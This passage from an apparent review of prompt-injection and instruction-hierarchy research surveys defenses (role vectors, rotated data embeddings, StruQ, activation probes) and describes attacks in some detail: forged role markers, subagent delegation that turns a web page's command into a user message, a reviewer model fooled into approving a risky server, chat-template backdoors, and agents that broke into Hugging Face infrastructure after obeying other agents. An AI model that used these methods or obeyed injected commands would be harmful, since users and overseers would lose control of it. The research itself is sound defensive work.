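Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the scores above 99% that OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card on tests with two ranks, such as attempts to extract a system prompt.

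The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model passes one of the new tasks only if it follows every winning instruction. The coding tasks have six winning style instructions on average. A model that followed each of them 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 61% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's best score on the coding tasks was 60.9%, with high reasoning effort. Without reasoning, it scored 15.5%.

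However, more conflicts made the tasks harder. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and compared prompts that had 6 ranks and no conflicts with prompts that had 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, with the smallest drop for a small Qwen model and the largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 12-rank prompts also contained more instructions in total, so length may account for some of the drop.

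The format of the tags mattered too. In another version, instructions with larger numbers took priority, and the numbers could take any value. On the coding tasks, this version lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and raised it by 5.9 points for Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers then shifted each number by up to 3 without changing the order, which should not affect a model that has fully learned the rule. The verdict changed on 3.7% to 17.1% of the tasks, depending on the model, although some of these changes would presumably occur if the same prompt ran twice.

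Text tags also bring back the weakness of early role labels, because anyone who can write in the prompt can type a tag. The proposal relies on trusted software to assign the numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could give a malicious instruction a high rank, but they leave such attacks to later work.

### Misread roles and ignored ranks

An agent that obeys a command from a web page may have misidentified the command's role or ignored that role's rank, and these failures need different remedies.

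Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to locate such failures by reading the written reasoning of three models: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sorted each failure by the first step that went wrong:

1. The reasoning left out or misstated a relevant instruction.
2. The reasoning included the instructions but resolved the conflict incorrectly.
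3. The reasoning resolved the conflict correctly, but the reply broke the rule anyway.

The researchers used existing tests in which a user's request conflicts with a system message, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. The models generally broke the instruction hierarchy more often as the number of exchanges grew. On formatting rules, Qwen's failures shifted from resolving the conflict incorrectly to overlooking the system message's instruction. On safety rules, Qwen mostly resolved the conflict incorrectly, while Claude mostly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. In one such case, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it while translating its system message into pseudocode.

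The sorting doesn't fully separate misread roles from ignored ranks, because the second category includes both models that attribute an instruction to the wrong source and models that identify the source correctly but follow the lower-ranked instruction. The method also depends on a judge model and on written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced the reply.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the second failure. A system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, but never with eight. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right. So Gemma could recognize both the conflict and the ranking, but it may have overlooked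 the system message until the question drew attention to it.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability as a defense. In one version, a parallel copy of the model looks for conflicts in the input. If it finds one, the software discards the reply in progress, inserts a warning and starts again. In the other, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary. Reviewing the draft removed 81% to 99% of failures on formatting rules across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

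The defenses were weaker against attacks that adapted to the model's replies. On GPT-5.3, the parallel check cut successful attacks by 45% and the review of drafts by 30%. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the parallel check had warned the model about the conflict and the model broke the rule anyway, so a failure to detect the conflict can't explain those results.

A more direct test would ask the model in a separate run who sent a request, as Edelman and colleagues did, and compare the answer with what the model does. For a command hidden in a tool result, there are four possible outcomes:

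| Source the model names | Does it obey? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | It follows the hierarchy |
| Tool | Yes | It knows the source but ignores the rank |
| User | Yes | It has misread the role |
| User | No | It has misread the role, but something else prevented the action |

The last outcome would count as a success in an ordinary security test, even though the model might obey a less suspicious command from the same source.

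The same ambiguity affects Chen and colleagues' account of a real incident in 2026, in which OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. They may have mistaken those messages for instructions from someone with authority, or they may have correctly identified the sender as another agent and given it too much authority.

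Training on conflicting instructions can teach a model which role should take priority. But if the model attributes a web page's command to the user, it will give that command the user's priority, even if it has learned the ranking perfectly. Correcting that mistake requires a more reliable signal of where the text came from (see "Marking the source of text inside the model").

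## Marking the source of text inside the model

A role marker takes up a few tokens at the edge of a message, and the model has to track the role through all the text that follows. But the software that assembles the prompt has access to the source of every token, so it could label each one. An attacker who writes the text of a web page could not change these labels.

### A role vector for every token

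Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, divided the input into four segments: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. Each segment has a learned vector, which the software adds to the input vector of every token in that segment:

input = E(token) + r(segment).

In a model whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, the four role vectors add only 16,384 numbers to the billions it already has. The model learns them during fine-tuning, along with its other weights.

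The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 52,000 instruction examples, then gave it 208 tasks in which the data contained a command to print the word "hacked". They tried four versions of the attack. In the strongest, the data imitated the template's own text labels, so that the model seemed to have answered already and the user seemed to have made a new request. The attack success rates were:

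| Training examples | Attack | Text labels | Reserved delimiters | Role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forged labels | 95.2% | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary | Average of all four | 49.2% | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Half with injections | Average of all four | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Half with injections | Average, command at both ends of the data | 19.5% | 17.1% | 9.7% |

Reserved delimiters (new special tokens) hardly helped without training against injections. The training examples put the injected command at the end of the data, and all three models did worse when it also appeared at the beginning. Role vectors reduced this dependence on position but did not remove it.

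The method did little harm to the quality of replies. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model, all six models scored between 72.1% and 73.8%. In a second set of tests on Llama-3-8B, whose template already uses special tokens, role vectors lowered the average success rate across several kinds of attack by up to 18.7 points. Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and they acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attacks that adapt to it.

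### Rotating the vectors of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, distinguish only between instructions and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual input vectors. For data tokens, the software takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

Suppose input vectors had only two numbers and the vector for "delete" was (3, 1). The word would enter the model as (3, 1) in an instruction and as (−1, 3) in an email. The two vectors are equally long but at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If part of the model recognizes the word by computing 3x₁ + x₂, it gets 10 in the instruction and 0 in the email.

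The rotation turns every word in the email by the same angle, so the words keep their relations to one another. If "report" is (1, 2) and "delete" is (3, 1), their product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. After rotation the two words are (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their product is still 5. Fine-tuning therefore only has to teach the model to read data words in the new orientation.

Adding a role vector instead raises both results by the same amount. If the vector for data is (2, 2), "delete" becomes (5, 3) and the same computation gives 18 instead of 10. "Report" becomes (3, 4), and its result goes from 5 to 13. A model could therefore cancel the role vector by subtracting a constant, which may be why the rotation's effect lasts longer inside the model.

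In two dimensions, another word's ordinary vector might be (−1, 3), and an instruction containing it would look the same as data containing "delete". Real input vectors have thousands of numbers, which makes such a coincidence very unlikely.

### How the two methods compare

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instruction examples, without any attacks. They compared rotation and role vectors with a standard model whose prompt used special tokens and a written explanation to separate instructions from data. Their separation score is high if a model carries out an unrelated command in the instructions but ignores the same command in the data. The scores for four of the models, in percent, were:

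| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: role vectors | Separation: rotation | AlpacaEval: standard | AlpacaEval: role vectors | AlpacaEval: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 85.3 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

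Rotation improved separation on all six models. Zverev and colleagues report no loss of performance, which is roughly true of the four models in the table. But on a separate measure of how often a model carries out the instructions it should, rotation lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 70.3% to 63.0% and Mistral-7B from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to an unreliable measure, since the model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

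Rotation also made prompt injections less successful. On a benchmark of commands hidden in emails, tables and web text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. For the "hacked" attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. When the command appeared at both ends of the data, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but almost all of that drop came from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The other four models averaged about 50% with and without rotation.

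The two papers report different results for role vectors. Both tested Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning on versions of the same dataset. In Wu and colleagues' test, role vectors reduced the success rate of forged labels from 95.2% to 59.6%. In Zverev and colleagues' test, the attack worked about 97% of the time on the standard model and 98.6% with role vectors. The second test used different training settings and a stronger standard model, and either might explain the difference. Until someone finds the cause, a developer shouldn't count on the benefit that Wu and colleagues reported.

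Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B suggest why rotation worked better. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer. The probes were always right at the first layer with either method. Their accuracy stayed high with rotation, but with role vectors it dropped in later layers to about the level of the standard model.

They also tested whether the model used the rotation. In 1,000 examples with a command in the data, they removed the rotation from only the command's token vectors. The words and their positions stayed the same, yet the model carried out the command almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself helps the model ignore commands in data.

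Both methods label text by the channel it arrived through, which doesn't always indicate whose instructions it contains. If a user pastes an article into a chat, a command hidden in the article would get the user's label. Instructions in a project's files would get the data label, even though a coding agent should follow some of them. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to applications that can already identify which text is data, such as email clients.

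### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues changed the position numbers of tokens because of the shortcuts they had found in fine-tuned models. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token normally gets position k + 1. They gave it position k + 1 + d instead and numbered the rest of the user's message from there. This puts every user token d positions farther from every system token and leaves distances within each message unchanged.

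They chose d = 512 for Llama-3-8B and d = 256 for Gemma-2-9b by testing several values on separate data. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted after fine-tuning on the original 2,300 harmless examples. "Trained markers" means that fine-tuning also adjusted the input vectors of the role markers. The attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust.

| Attack | Llama: standard | Llama: trained markers | Llama: gap | Gemma: standard | Gemma: trained markers | Gemma: gap |
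|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, ask for a summary | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extract the prompt | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, force access | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against the prompt extraction attacks, though it made Llama slightly worse on one set. Llama's accuracy at checking ordinary passwords fell from 98% to 96%, and its replies to general instructions drifted no further from the original model's than after standard fine-tuning.

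A gap is a less direct label than a role vector or a rotation. In a system message of more than 512 tokens, some words are already that far apart, so the model can't tell from distance alone that the role has changed. Wang and colleagues tested only a system message followed by one user message, and it is unclear how large the gaps should be in a long conversation with many tool results.

### Forged markers as a test

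These designs should make forged markers less effective, since every token of a forged message would still be labeled with its true source. Edelman and colleagues do not mention ASIDE, but they point out that the papers proposing role vectors, position gaps and separate streams for each role did not test these methods on forged special tokens.

The closest published test is the forged-label attack, which copies the plain-text labels of a template. The label on every token did not stop the tested models from following these forged labels. Zverev and colleagues' averages imply that rotation reduced the attack's success rate from about 97% to 62% on Llama-2-13B, but only from about 97% to 85% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the command appeared at both ends of the data, the attack succeeded more often on the rotated Mistral model (23.6%) than on the standard one (1.9%).

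In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues always give special tokens their instruction vectors. If someone typed a marker into an email and the tokenizer turned it into a real special token, applying that rule would let it enter the model unrotated, just like a marker from the template. If the software instead rotated everything in the email, the typed marker would have a different vector from a genuine one. Researchers could test both versions by measuring the identity gap for each.

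### Reserved delimiters and StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) keeps markers at the boundaries but is designed to make them impossible to forge. It replaces the text labels of a common template with five special tokens that appear nowhere else. A filter deletes the text of these tokens from untrusted data. It runs repeatedly, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into a new marker. The filter also removes double hash signs, which had worked fairly well as a substitute for the real marker.

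The researchers then fine-tune a base model on instruction examples, half of them unchanged. In the other half, they add an instruction from a different example to the data, if there is any. They sometimes put a fake answer and made-up delimiters before the added instruction. The correct reply always answers only the original instruction.

They tested the system on two models by hiding a command to print "Hacked!" in the data. The attack success rates were:

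| Attack | Llama-7B: undefended | Llama-7B: StruQ | Mistral-7B: undefended | Mistral-7B: StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer, nearly identical delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Attacker model rewrites the command | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Gradient search for added text | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

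AlpacaEval scores barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

The filter deletes the real delimiters, so the second row's result depends partly on the filter. The third row tests the training better, because the filter does not catch the altered delimiters used there. The researchers tried nine variations, such as a different number of hash signs or a misspelled word, and reported the most successful. But they wrote these variations by hand, and in Zhan and colleagues' tests on other models, searching for new spellings restored most of the success an attack had lost.

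The last two rows show a larger weakness. An attacker model can fit the command to the task, for instance by asking a navigation assistant to announce the user's arrival by printing "hacked". About two-thirds of the injections it wrote against StruQ were closely related to the original instruction. The training examples contained only unrelated instructions, so a model could do well on them by ignoring whatever seemed out of place. The gradient search needs access to the model's weights, so it is a realistic threat mainly to open models.

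SecAlign, a 2025 successor, switches the training to preference optimization. The model sees two replies to the same poisoned input and learns to prefer the one that answers the developer over the one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign, a later version for newer Llama models, gives untrusted data its own role in the chat template. Both still mark the data only at its boundaries.

### Detecting text attributed to the wrong role

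Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks whether it has assigned the wrong role to a passage. The software running the model records which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm if the model's activations represent that text as the user's words.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect injections by asking the model who had sent each passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of the tool result in every injection tested and never in clean conversations, so these errors perfectly separated the two in that test. When the injection also told the model to say that everything came from a tool, the detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

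They then trained linear probes to predict, for each token, whether the model treats it as part of a tool result. The training conversations used the model's real role markers but filled the messages with random tokens, so the probes couldn't identify the sender from the words. The probes combined activations from every layer. The software scored each tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker couldn't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

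On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of successful injections without flagging any clean example. They also caught all the injections that told the model to lie about the source. Probes trained on realistic injections did worse. So did the best of more than 100 versions per model based on Ye and colleagues' original method, which used single messages of web text instead of whole conversations.

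The alarm had no false positives in 2,156 clean runs and conversations, but even if these were typical of real use, that result would be consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent reading 1,000 tool results a day would have one or two false alarms a day. The researchers also read the detection rate from a curve drawn on the test data, while a developer would have to set the alarm threshold in advance. Customer support logs could be especially difficult, because they contain real requests from users inside a tool result.

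The probes can detect an injection only if the model represents the injected text as coming from the wrong source. If the model correctly represents a command as web page text and follows it anyway, the probes have no mismatch to detect. The sentence about lying targeted the model's answers, not its activations, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would resist an attacker trying to fool them.

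According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes using linear probes to flag injected instructions. A probe for instructions in general could in principle catch a command whose source the model has identified correctly.

### Is perfect prevention impossible?

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue from three results that no amount of training can guarantee complete protection in a model that processes instructions and data together. They define a model as having semantic-faithful control if rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes the model's decisions about refusals, tool use, routing or memory.

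The first concerns how well anyone could identify the source of a piece of text from its representation in the model. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if their representations never overlap. Suppose a representation has only two possible values, and trusted text produces the first value 70% of the time and untrusted text 30%. TV is then 0.4, and the best guess is wrong 30% of the time.

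A standard model gives a token the same input vector whoever wrote it, so some error in identifying the token's source from that vector is inevitable. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a sample of user messages. In later layers, a token's representation also reflects its context, so they have to assume that the distributions of system and user representations overlap.

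That assumption doesn't hold for every model of this kind. Edelman and colleagues' two-layer construction gives a word the same input vector in every role, yet always identifies the sender correctly. Pant and colleagues object that attackers can forge markers, but forgeries made of ordinary tokens don't affect this construction.

The second result is that untrusted text enters the computation that determines the model's actions. This holds whenever the model pays some attention to that text, as any model must to summarize an email. The text can therefore influence an action, but the result does not prove that harmful influence is unavoidable.

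The third result is that correct behavior on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behavior on other wordings of the same requests if nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat them alike. A request can be reworded in endless ways without changing its meaning, and training can include only finitely many of them.

Together, the results support the claim that training alone can't guarantee the right decision on a new wording. But the last step of the proof concludes that the model gets the new wording wrong. That doesn't follow, because a model can be right about cases that nobody has checked. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the definition.

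Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every command on a web page, however the command was worded, would satisfy the property and still be completely vulnerable to injection. In Pant and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused all five injections. The injections still changed the length and wording of the replies, which the researchers count as evidence of influence but not as a violation of the property.

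Pant and colleagues write that ASIDE provides the kind of separation their theorem requires. The first result does not apply to the input vectors in ASIDE or in the role-vector method, because both methods give the same word different vectors in instructions and data. The probes' perfect accuracy at the first layer confirms this. Position gaps and StruQ leave the input vectors of ordinary words unchanged.

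But the other two results still apply to ASIDE. Its rotated tokens go through the same attention layers as all other tokens, and the model still has to learn from examples to ignore commands in them. The theorem does not apply to designs that restrict what untrusted text can reach, such as separate encoders with a limited connection between them, or a program outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow (see "Should structure carry trust?").

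## Who writes the structure and who checks it

Role vectors, rotated inputs and position gaps all depend on the software around the model to label the text. If that software labels an attacker's text as the user's, even a model that reads every label correctly will treat the text as the user's request.

### The path of a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a program by following a web page, and a stranger has added a harmful command to that page. Several pieces of software, controlled by different people, handle the command before the model reads it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the command reaches it through a request to the provider's API, the interface that other software uses to access the model.

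| Step | Who controls it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Its author, or anyone who can post on it | The words, including any imitation of a marker |
| Tool that fetches the page | The tool's developer | Whether the text arrives raw or in a format such as JSON |
| Harness | The harness's developer | Which role the text gets, and whether later copies keep it |
| API request | The model's provider | Which roles exist and which requests the service rejects |
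| Chat template | The provider, or whoever packaged a downloadable model | Which markers surround the text and what else enters the prompt |
| Tokenizer | Whoever runs the model | Whether a typed marker becomes a special token |

A stranger may write the text that a tool returns, but the harness assigns the text its first role, using the labels the provider offers. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these labels across three companies. OpenAI and Google give a tool's output its own type of message or item. Anthropic puts it in a labeled block inside a user message, so a harness that pastes the same text into that message without the block presents it as the user's words.

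### Harnesses that raise the role of a text

Harnesses also assign different roles to the same kind of file. Many projects include instructions for coding agents in a file often named AGENTS.md. He et al. found that Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, loads this file at the level of a user message, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the level of a system message. A person who can edit the file therefore has more authority over some agents than over others.

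A text's role can also change when the harness copies it. An agent can delegate a task to a subagent, another model run with its own conversation. The harness presents the task to the subagent as a user message, although the main agent wrote it. If the main agent took the task from a web page, a command written by a stranger now has a genuine user marker. He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation. It happens without anyone forging a marker or the subagent misreading one.

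In one test, an attacker's file contained instructions for Codex to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer. The main agent, running GPT-5.5, inspected the server and refused. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server. The researchers repeated the test with Codex's automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had given no approval, but the delegated message included a statement that its sender knew the risks, and the reviewer mistook the sender for the user.

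The larger evaluation covered six harnesses and 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. The researchers first left the attacker's text in a tool result and tried three known kinds of attack, including forged reasoning and forged markers. They then used delegation. A goal counted as reached if one of up to ten attempts succeeded. These are the results without a reviewer:

| Harness and model | Goals reached from a tool result (best of three methods) | Goals reached by delegation | Success per attempt by delegation |
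|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Attacks with forged markers achieved 3 goals on Gemini CLI and none on the other five harnesses, where the models often recognized the markers as an attack. So a real user message worked on current models where a forged one mostly failed.

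However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role label. A subagent starts a new conversation and never sees the file that might have signaled an attack. The researchers also adapted the delegation attack to each harness, while the older attacks followed published designs. A cleaner test would give the subagent the same short task with a label identifying it as another agent's words.

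Three of the harnesses offer an automatic reviewer. With it switched on, none of the attacks from a tool result succeeded, but attacks through delegation still achieved all 13 goals on all three. Codex's reviewer can read the working agent's messages and open the files involved, while Claude Code's can do neither. But both infer what the user wants from the user messages in the record, so a false user label misleads both.

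He and colleagues also got attackers' instructions into the system prompt of a subagent. When the prompt openly included the harmful goal, Claude Code reached none of the 13 goals, Codex 7 and OpenCode all 13, so even a genuine system label did not make every model obey. When the harmful code was in a separate file and the prompt contained only an instruction to use it, all six harnesses reached every goal.

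Text can also gain a role without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later return the saved text as a user message. The researchers tested four such features across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and attacks through each one achieved all 13 of the attackers' goals. In Claude Code, the reviewer never saw the text of the scheduled task.

### Escaping designed for web pages

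Many applications build prompts from a prompt template, a form with fixed instructions and a slot for data such as a customer's email. A prompt template is separate from the chat template, although some prompt templates also contain role markers. Handlebars, a popular templating library, can insert the data unchanged or escape it first. Escaping replaces characters such as angle brackets and quotation marks, which have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages. The Handlebars documentation presents the escaped form as the safe default.

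Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, found that whether this default also protects a prompt depends on how the markers are spelled. ChatML, Llama 3 and XML-style markers contain angle brackets, so escaping changes all of them. It also changes Llama 2's angle-bracket markers, but not its square-bracket ones. Markdown headings and the old "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels pass through unchanged.

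Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. In half of the attacks, the inserted text told the model to drop its task and print a code word. The success rates for GPT-4o mini show the pattern most clearly:

| Markers in the prompt and the attack | Marker types that survive escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
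| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping lowered the success rate only where it changed the markers. It made less difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which followed the inserted command more than 90% of the time with or without escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never followed the command, so the model mattered more than the escaping.

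The rows of the table differ in both the attacker's markers and the markers around the developer's instructions, so the plain command's 88% success rate doesn't establish that an attacker should leave out the markers. ChatML's low rates could mean that its forged markers are weak or that its genuine markers help the model resist. Putting the plain command inside a ChatML prompt would distinguish these two explanations.

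Rashidi sent each complete prompt as one user message, so the markers presumably reached the models as ordinary tokens. Escaping could matter more on a server that turns typed markers into special tokens. Developers can leave escaping on without any downside, but they shouldn't rely on it unless it covers the characters in their model's markers.

### Templates that come with the model

A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language that can test conditions, repeat steps and add text. The software that runs the model executes the template at every request. In GGUF, a common format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights. Model developers often publish only the full-size version, and volunteers make the compressed copies that people run. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April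 2026.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that anyone who republishes a model file containing a chat template can plant a backdoor by editing the template, without changing the weights. The altered template works normally until the user's message contains a chosen phrase, then adds a hidden instruction to the system message.

They tested 18 models from seven families in four conditions: a clean or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. Each condition used 500 factual questions. The hidden instruction asked for answers that were plausible but wrong. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by less than 2 points on average. One model had correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become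 a priest, but with the backdoor active it said a doctor.

A second hidden instruction told models to include a link chosen by the attacker. Models included the link in about 90% of replies when it was visible, and never did so unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present. The researchers ran three of the models on four inference engines, and the results differed by less than 5% on average.

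Agents were also vulnerable. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction took effect in 60.9% of cases for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, compared with at most 0.8% without the trigger. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower rate to the way it reasons, not to resistance. In most cases where the attack failed, Qwen either ran out of tokens while reasoning or reasoned only about the user's task. However, reasoning only about the user's task is hard to tell apart from resistance. In a small demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four runs with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

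The abstract's claim that the backdoor bypassed every defense the benchmarks offered is too strong. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defense, a warning in the prompt, cut the backdoor's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task. These defenses target commands in tool results or user input, so they were unlikely to stop an instruction in a genuine system message. Better role perception wouldn't help either, because the model would correctly identify the instruction as part of the system message.

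The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contained only ordinary template commands that add words to a prompt. Restricting what code a template can run would therefore not stop the attack. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

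Templates are short, readable text, so they are easier to inspect than billions of weights. A developer can compare a downloaded template with the original publisher's version. But many organizations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety instructions, so a difference does not prove an attack. A scanner could instead look for the combination of features typical of a backdoor, but Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could disguise those features.

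### Typed tokens that crash the server

Special tokens can affect the serving software as well as the model. In *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues reported that special tokens typed into an ordinary text message could crash several widely used programs for running models. The software treated the tokens as its own control signals and looked for data that the request did not contain. One server often handles requests from many customers, so a single message could interrupt service for all of them.

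The flaw also affected commercial cloud services. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the developers of vLLM fixed it. Meta considered the flaw a problem only for the person who sends the message, and the talk lists four other projects that had not responded. Ding and colleagues looked for a way to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, but they tested the software only from the outside. Removing special tokens from user text would prevent the crashes, just as it prevents users from forging markers with genuine special tokens.

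### Control over the model's side of the conversation

A provider can reject requests based on their structure. Anthropic has done this increasingly in 2026, starting with prefills, in which the developer writes the beginning of the assistant's turn. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* once recommended prefills as a "powerful technique" for keeping the model in a format or a role-play character. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not accept them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes give no reason for the change. It blocks attacks that use a prefill to get past the opening words of a refusal, but Anthropic may not have made it for safety.

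Developers had to adapt software that relied on ending a request with an assistant message. Agno's *Append Trailing User Message* describes how one agent framework adds a user message after the assistant's, with the text "continue" unless the developer chooses another. The added message makes the request valid, though no user wrote it.

Opus 5.5 adds two more limits, described in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Developers can't switch off the model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, and they can't force the model to call a tool. The two limits are probably connected, because Anthropic's older guide, *Extended thinking*, described forced tool use as incompatible with thinking. Developers can still forbid tool calls or explain in the prompt when the model should use a tool.

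### Checks on the model's reasoning

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks. The developer's software sends them back with the next request so the model can build on its earlier reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a signature on each block lets the service verify that Claude produced it.

On newer models, the API also checks everything that preceded the block. If the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message has changed since Claude wrote the block, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies automatically only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

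The check is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that someone could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The article says that distillers do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. It does not present the check as a defense against prompt injection.

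On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use it. This also protects privacy, because a leaked conversation doesn't expose the reasoning inside it. How the context check is enforced can vary when requests pass through another company. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, tells developers that enforcement depends on which provider serves the request.

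The check can't distinguish a harmful edit from a useful one. If a developer finds an injected command in an agent's history and deletes it, the later thinking blocks no longer match. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers to remove those blocks too. This is sensible after an injection because the blocks may repeat the attacker's text, but the model also loses any other reasoning in them.

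### System messages in the middle of a conversation

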